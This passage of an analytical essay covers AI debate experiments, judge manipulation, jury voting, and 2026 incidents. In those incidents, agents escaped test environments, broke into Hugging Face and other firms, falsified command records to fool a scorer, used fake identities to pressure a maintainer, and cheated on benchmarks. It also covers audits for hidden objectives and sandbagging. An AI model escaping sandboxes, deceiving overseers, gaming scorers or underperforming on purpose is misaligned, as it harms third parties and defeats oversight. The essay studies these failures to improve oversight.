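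In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a mathematics test and described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. This capability apparently differs from the ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own but benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. A company could plant known errors in some solutions to test in advance whether the critic finds them and the judge verifies the critic's claims.

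### People who changed their minds and models that did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who started with true or false beliefs about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to choose between two statements about American policy towards them, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then choose again.

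The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The study analysed 507 human judgments, but these were spread across five experiments. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in the basic debate experiment, with a net gain of 15 correct answers.

This is reasonable evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that debate leaves people better informed than consultancy does, because the two groups had different starting points and chance could easily explain the final nine-point gap. In another condition, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is also not clearly better than guessing.

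The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could give them little new information.

Carro and colleagues also told the judge models to adopt true or false beliefs about each topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% across both kinds of belief. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told each judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

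### Rhetoric that moves a verdict

People can change their minds for bad reasons too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or reordering information so that early facts would dominate.

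These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If half of judges would normally favour one side, about 59% would favour it after the manipulation. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had influenced at least one of six AI judges and had not backfired with any of them. The result therefore applies to techniques chosen because they seemed to work. Training would select techniques in a similar way, which makes the experiment more relevant to trained debaters.

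A bigger limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. In a live debate, the opponent could point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, and would have a reason to. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable when nobody answers the trick, but it does not measure how much an opponent could reduce the effect.

The techniques helped whichever side used them, honest or dishonest. If both debaters used them equally well, some of the effects might cancel out. Even then, the reward would partly depend on style, and training would make both debaters more manipulative.

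The order of speeches can also affect the result. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge decided debates on moral and other subjective questions. When debaters took turns, it favoured the second speaker, who could answer the latest argument and have the last word. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they had consistently chosen before the debate, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when a different AI judge compared individual arguments, it rated those for the opposite positions higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge that rewards good writing might therefore favour a debater defending something it does not believe.

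### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What the judge received | Training for debate | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Evidence from a text only the debaters could read | No | People and models | Better verdicts than consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues | A critique of a mathematical solution | Yes | Weaker model | Less judge hacking and a more accurate solver |
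| Elasky and colleagues | A critique of code or a puzzle solution | No | Weaker models | Gains for three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments about factual claims | No | People and models | People improved; models mixed |
| Liu and colleagues | Two interpretations of the same evidence | No, but researchers manipulated one side | People | Verdicts moved towards the manipulated side |

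Debate helps most reliably when it gives the judge something new to check, such as a passage from a hidden text, a number that makes a program fail, or a missing step in a proof. A judge with a false belief about a familiar subject has a harder task, because she must give up the belief as well as understand the argument. A judge choosing between two interpretations of the same facts may have nothing decisive to check, so the debaters' style can influence her more.

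The studies also measure different kinds of success, and a debate format can work as a training method but fail as a final check. In Wells's study, the critic made the judge worse while the solver kept improving. This can happen if, for example, a judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions still get four times as much reward on average, so training still favors them. But the judge would be almost useless for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of code, because it rejects most of the good ones.

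Training can also reverse an early result in either direction. Before training, a critic may make useful objections because it hasn't learned which false ones succeed, and a solver may seem safe without a critic because it hasn't learned to impersonate the judge. Experiments with finished models therefore reveal little about what either will do after thousands of rounds of training.

Most of the encouraging results come from mathematics, code and logic, where researchers can check the judge's verdict. But companies most need help with questions such as whether a design is safe or a research plan is sound. On these questions, critics can point to a decisive mistake less often, and it is harder for researchers to tell whether the judge was right.

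### Opposing experts in court

Psychologists and economists have run similar experiments on court procedure. In an inquisitorial system, the official who decides the case also leads the investigation, while in an adversarial system each side presents its own evidence. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared the two in experiments published in 1975, and claimed that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts and reducing bias. Other effects matter too. In a later laboratory experiment, inquisitorial procedure led to less spending on litigation and fewer settlements, and it tended to strengthen deterrence.

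*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment closer to AI debate. Participants acting as jurors had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a mathematics problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before choosing, they heard from two other participants, the experts, who had seen the correct answer. One expert earned money if the jurors chose correctly and the other if they chose incorrectly, but the jurors did not know which was which.

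Jurors did better than people who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts, who could lie without penalty. Most of the benefit came from problems on which both experts gave the correct answer, because jurors assumed that matching answers were true. A debate critic that never concedes removes this signal of agreement, as Kenton's critic nearly did by the end of training.

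Penalties for lying, or a threat that someone would verify the answer, often made experts more honest and further improved jurors' decisions. Small penalties could work as well as large ones. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons and always gave conflicting answers, yet jurors still did better than when the experts gave no reasons. So the reasons helped jurors choose between a liar and an honest expert.

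In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing answers alone did not close the gap between jurors with low and high scores on a standard mathematics test, but that adding penalties, verification or an exchange of reasons did. These measures were less successful at closing the gap between decisions on hard and easy problems. AI debate may likewise help weaker judges catch up with stronger ones but do less to help them judge hard questions as well as easy ones.

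These experts had seen the correct answer, whereas an AI critic may be as mistaken as the solver. The results still suggest that developers could take points from any critic that invents a quotation during debate training, since a program can easily check whether a quotation appears in the solver's text.

Research on expert witnesses is less encouraging. The psychologist Margaret Kovera's summary *Expert Evidence* reports that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flawed research methods. An opposing expert tends to make them more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. Jurors apparently conclude that experts will say whatever their side pays for, or that scientists disagree. Critics who always object could likewise lead people judging AI systems to reject honest answers along with false ones.

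### Juries and weighted votes

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. When judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three judges and 71% with seven. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a vote among seven reduces accuracy to 29%. If all seven make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single judge.

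Carro and colleagues found some benefit from combining people's answers, but most of the gain came from the debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards. Votes weighted by each person's stated confidence were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% afterwards. Individuals were right about 61% of the time after debate, so voting added only a few points. The percentages also imply that weighted voting beat simple voting by only two group decisions out of 72, too few to show that weighting helps.

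Discussion did not help people further. In the discussion groups, 63.0% of people had the right answer before they talked to one another, and 62.2% did afterwards. Since votes are also easier to collect, this evidence gives little reason to add a discussion.

None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, and increasing the panel from three to seven made no reliable difference. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, minority judges who held the correct belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time.

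Discussion worked better when the judges differed. In panels of seven that mixed models from several companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic profiles, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Still, a developer with a fixed budget should probably spend it on judges from different companies before adding more copies of one judge.

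Even varied judges can make systematic errors. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, found that one judge rated answers from its own model family about one point higher than it should have. Averaging the judges' scores does not remove this kind of error, and one unreliable judge can make an otherwise good panel less reliable. The paper also cites earlier work on psychosis safety in which the best single judge scored 0.75 on a measure of agreement and the jury scored 0.74.

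*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines a stricter rule for AI-written database queries, which accepts a query only if every judge approves it. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 20% of bad queries and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, together they accept only 0.8% of bad queries but reject 27% of good ones. This could be worthwhile before an agent permanently deletes records, but wasteful for a draft that someone will review anyway. If all three judges wrongly accept the same bad queries, the rule still lets through 20% of them, and the unanimous approval gives the developer false reassurance.

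A trained debater has an incentive to look for arguments that fool every judge on a panel. Carro's debaters weren't trained to debate, so the improvement from mixed panels may not last once debaters learn to exploit them. Developers could make panels harder to exploit by changing the judges during training and keeping some judges out of training altogether, as with a held-back monitor.

Judges' confidence can also help a developer decide which verdicts to check again. In Carro's data, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judgments. But only 27.6% of judgments were made with that much confidence. A developer could send the verdicts given with less confidence to a specialist or test them directly, but she should also recheck a sample of the others, because a persuasive liar would try to make judges confident.

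## Who has caught AI systems' deception and misconduct so far

In a debate, the judge at least knows that somebody disputes the answer. In most incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, nobody questioned what the agents were doing until after they had broken into another organisation's computers. The companies had detailed records of their agents' actions, but often had not looked at them or did not understand them.

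### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected an intruder, cut off its access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

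On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to agents that had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert about those attacks the day before had led its staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own investigation, and had found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces the intruder left.

OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognise the intruders as its own agents. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that it had earlier warnings:

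- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They closed that route, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant.

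This is poor support for the idea that an overseer with full access will catch misconduct in time. Part of the problem was that OpenAI already had better monitoring tools but did not use them in research tests. It later ran the reviewing model from its coding product on a sample of the agents' transcripts, and this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

Hugging Face noticed sooner because the break-in was on its own systems. But it could see only that someone had broken in, and it needed records from OpenAI, the overseer, to learn that the intruders were AI agents working on a test.

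### What outside investigators added

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators' account differs from OpenAI's in two ways. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. Both statements can be true if those logs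 are different from the transcripts the investigators read, but neither account shows whether they are.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, it provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR says the additional transcripts substantially deepened its understanding of the incident.

The three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not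 confident that they would have noticed any.

OpenAI controlled the investigation's scope and could remove any non-public information from the published account. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, so the investigators did not examine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to be lenient.

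### Anthropic's search of its old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, left them connected.

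The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. As victims, they had the motive to look that people rely on when they argue for leaving detection to later opponents, but the intrusions left no damage that they recognised. Once Anthropic had a reason to search old transcripts, it found in a day what everybody had missed for up to three months.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside review had already improved the company's own work. Anthropic said it had not yet studied this incident as closely as the others, partly because it was about seven months old and involved an early version of a superseded model.

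It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few outsiders could have done this, even if they were willing to pay for it, because they did not have the transcripts.

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation of why Claude had attacked real targets. In July it said Claude had believed they were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

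The correction mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's own security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript, with the evidence edited to make the target look more real, it usually continued the attack and stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of evidence without the earlier transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system.

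These experiments required rerunning the model, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do with the main model in their case. Even with reruns, the experiments did not establish whether Mythos 5 was lying or had reasoned its way into a convenient belief. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and its activations gave weak signs that it was less confident than its answers indicated.

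When Anthropic tested its newer tools on the old transcripts, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

### Fake identities and a suspicious maintainer

The clearest attempt to deceive people came in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

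In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The institute learned of this separately on 28 July, about three days after the unauthorised activity began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour. They had not been monitoring the agents' actions in the test itself.

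The maintainer did what a good opponent should do, with a reason to distrust new code, the ability to read it, and the power to reject it before it did any harm. But the maintainer could not have known that the fake accounts came from a government laboratory's test, or stopped the agent from trying elsewhere. AISI says the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases.

### Google and Meta

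Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and decided that it did not have to disclose them. The public found out in September after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Irregular had begun its own investigation after Anthropic contacted it on 27 July, which may be how the Gemini incidents came to light. Until September, Google had been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026), even though the break-ins had happened months earlier.

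Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

| Incident | What brought it to light | Time from conduct to discovery | Known attempt to deceive |
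|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | The victim's detection, then an alert at OpenAI | About 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | Falsified records, aimed at an automatic scorer; a misleading description of malicious code |
| Anthropic's first three | The company's search, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 months | No concealment found; one model's stated beliefs in doubt |
| Anthropic's fourth | The company, while preparing for METR's review | About 7 months | None found so far |
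| AISI's test | The institute's general security monitoring; a maintainer also rejected the code | About 3 days | Fake identities, aimed at members of the public |
| Google's Gemini | Unclear; Google learned at the end of July | 2 to 3 months | None reported |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |

### Break-ins are easier to notice than lies

Breaking into a company is serious misconduct, but it doesn't require lying to anyone. Only two of the incidents include a clear attempt to deceive. In both, the developer or tester first noticed odd network traffic or stolen credentials, and found the deception later in the transcripts.

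This limits what the incidents can show about catching dishonest AI. An intruder leaves traces on the victim's computers, and the victim has a strong motive to investigate them, whereas a coding agent that tampers with two tests and reports success leaves traces only in records the user may never open. The incidents also include only misconduct that somebody found, and nobody knows how many less obvious cases the same companies have missed.

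METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Because the total combines faked results with escapes, it can't show how often anyone catches a lie. A record of who noticed each incident, how long it took and whether the agent had tried to mislead someone would be more useful. Hochberg wants developers to report incidents to an independent body, along with their fixes and checks on whether the fixes worked, because only developers hold that evidence now.

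### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers can avoid the problem of undetected cases by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can compare how well auditors with different access find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers. They first used invented documents to teach it that these reward models had certain odd preferences, then trained it to satisfy some of them. The model also satisfied preferences that it had learned about from the documents but had never been rewarded for satisfying, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward models. It did not admit to this aim when asked.

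Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing what the flaw was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the training documents, examined the model's internal features and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the aim.

This result is cited more often than any other to support giving auditors deep access, but only one team lacked that access. A single failure would not be surprising even if such a team had a 50% chance of success. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

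Later exercises used many more attempts or models, and their results are less tidy.

| Exercise | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams found the aim |
| Marks and colleagues | Questions only | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic's auditing agents | An AI investigator with tools for questioning the model and examining its internals | 13% of single investigations; 42% when a system combined many |
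| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Questions only | No reliable detection |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Permission to train the model further | Hidden ability recovered consistently, with some false alarms |
| *AuditBench* | Various tools, inside and outside the model | An AI investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model |

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reused the model from the first exercise but replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. A single investigation usually failed, but combining the findings of many tripled the success rate. An opponent with the resources to search repeatedly therefore has an advantage, as long as the developer permits that many queries.

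In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to underperform on purpose and another team try to identify them. Questioning alone did not work, because a model that deliberately does badly can look just like a weaker model. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the models' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so the method could lead to false accusations. Outsiders usually cannot train a company's model, so catching this kind of dishonesty is left mostly to the developer or an auditor with its permission.

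*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not admit to when asked. An AI investigator uncovered these behaviours most often with tools that generated many varied questions. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator often used them poorly.

The exercises suggest that access matters most when a dishonest answer looks exactly like an honest one. If the flaw shows up in what a model says, an outsider who asks enough questions may find it. But every auditor had a reason to expect a flaw, and customers and researchers usually have none. In most of the exercises, the planted flaw was also fairly simple, and the model did not know it was being investigated.

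Outsiders can also compare models without looking for any particular flaw. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to the Chinese outlet East Money.

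A gap that large is useful to a company choosing a coding agent, and it gives developers a commercial reason to improve. The results also show that testers can catch a model cheating without access to its weights. They do not predict how often the same agents cheat in ordinary work, because Gray Swan built the scenarios to test for cheating. If developers start training on similar scenarios, a low rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognise them.

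### Outside reviewers who cannot show their evidence

Outsiders can check a company's statements as well as its models. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

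METR's finding is a clear example of an outsider with inside access correcting a developer on a matter that affects safety. But it concerns the company's account rather than anything a model said, and an understatement isn't necessarily a lie. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

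Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redaction also means readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. A rival expert cannot test the estimate the way an opponent in a debate or a lawsuit could.

Anthropic has offered METR better terms for investigating its break-ins than OpenAI did for Hugging Face. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. For now, companies decide case by case whether to allow this, usually after the public already knows that something went wrong.

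### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on insiders to explain the records. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI and described them as forthcoming. Those conversations became more sensitive in October.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking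 to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, even from a reviewer it invited. But employees who cannot tell which conversations are safe may say less to the next investigator, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A written list of what staff may tell an outside reviewer, agreed before the review starts, would protect both the company and its employees.

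### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Past cases suggest that insiders have reason to worry. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and at least 27 of the whistleblowers were insiders.

Between 17 and 20 people (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation. The range reflects cases that the records do not settle. Between 43% and 57% had their careers damaged, and four people received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report.

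Money was a motive in only 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards of 10% to 30% of any penalty, along with protection from retaliation and ways to report anonymously. Their cases support protection more strongly than rewards, since fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of the people in the sample and very few could have earned a reward.

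Beri and Baker describe serious limits in the sample. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones. Someone who suffered retaliation and achieved nothing would probably not be on the lists, and neither would someone who reported quietly and kept their job. The true rate of retaliation could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the sample. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent, whom a new law would most need to reach.

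Anonymity may also be harder to provide at an AI company than at the organisations in the sample, which had a median of about 38,000 employees. If only eight people know about a failed safety test, the company can narrow the source of an anonymous report to those eight.

### What the law gives opponents now

Laws already protect some AI insiders. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Those staff can sue if they are punished, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act's protections cover reports to state or federal authorities or to suitable people within the company. They do not mention outside evaluators such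 as METR. An engineer who discovers that a coding agent routinely lies to customers about its tests would probably have to rely on more general employment law.

Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, who often review transcripts, as well as employees.

Neither law offers a reward for information. An insider could earn a reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company had misled investors, or through a qui tam suit if it had knowingly defrauded the government. An insider who proves only that a model deceives its users would not qualify for either reward.

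Outside researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and testing whether a chatbot lies may not count as security research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to take such action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Such a promise protects researchers only from the companies that make it, and those companies can usually withdraw it.

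People harmed by an AI system can sue under ordinary contract, negligence and consumer protection law, but they first have to find out what happened. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their algorithms, and that stronger whistleblower protections could partly make up for this secrecy.

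A new EU product liability directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, will make evidence easier to get. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, can presume that the product was defective. This is close to what a customer suing over a coding agent would need. However, the directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who had only paid a wrong bill.

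The US proposals that would help opponents most are not yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would clearly have benefited. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so it combines a right to sue afterwards with an overseer that the company does not employ. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
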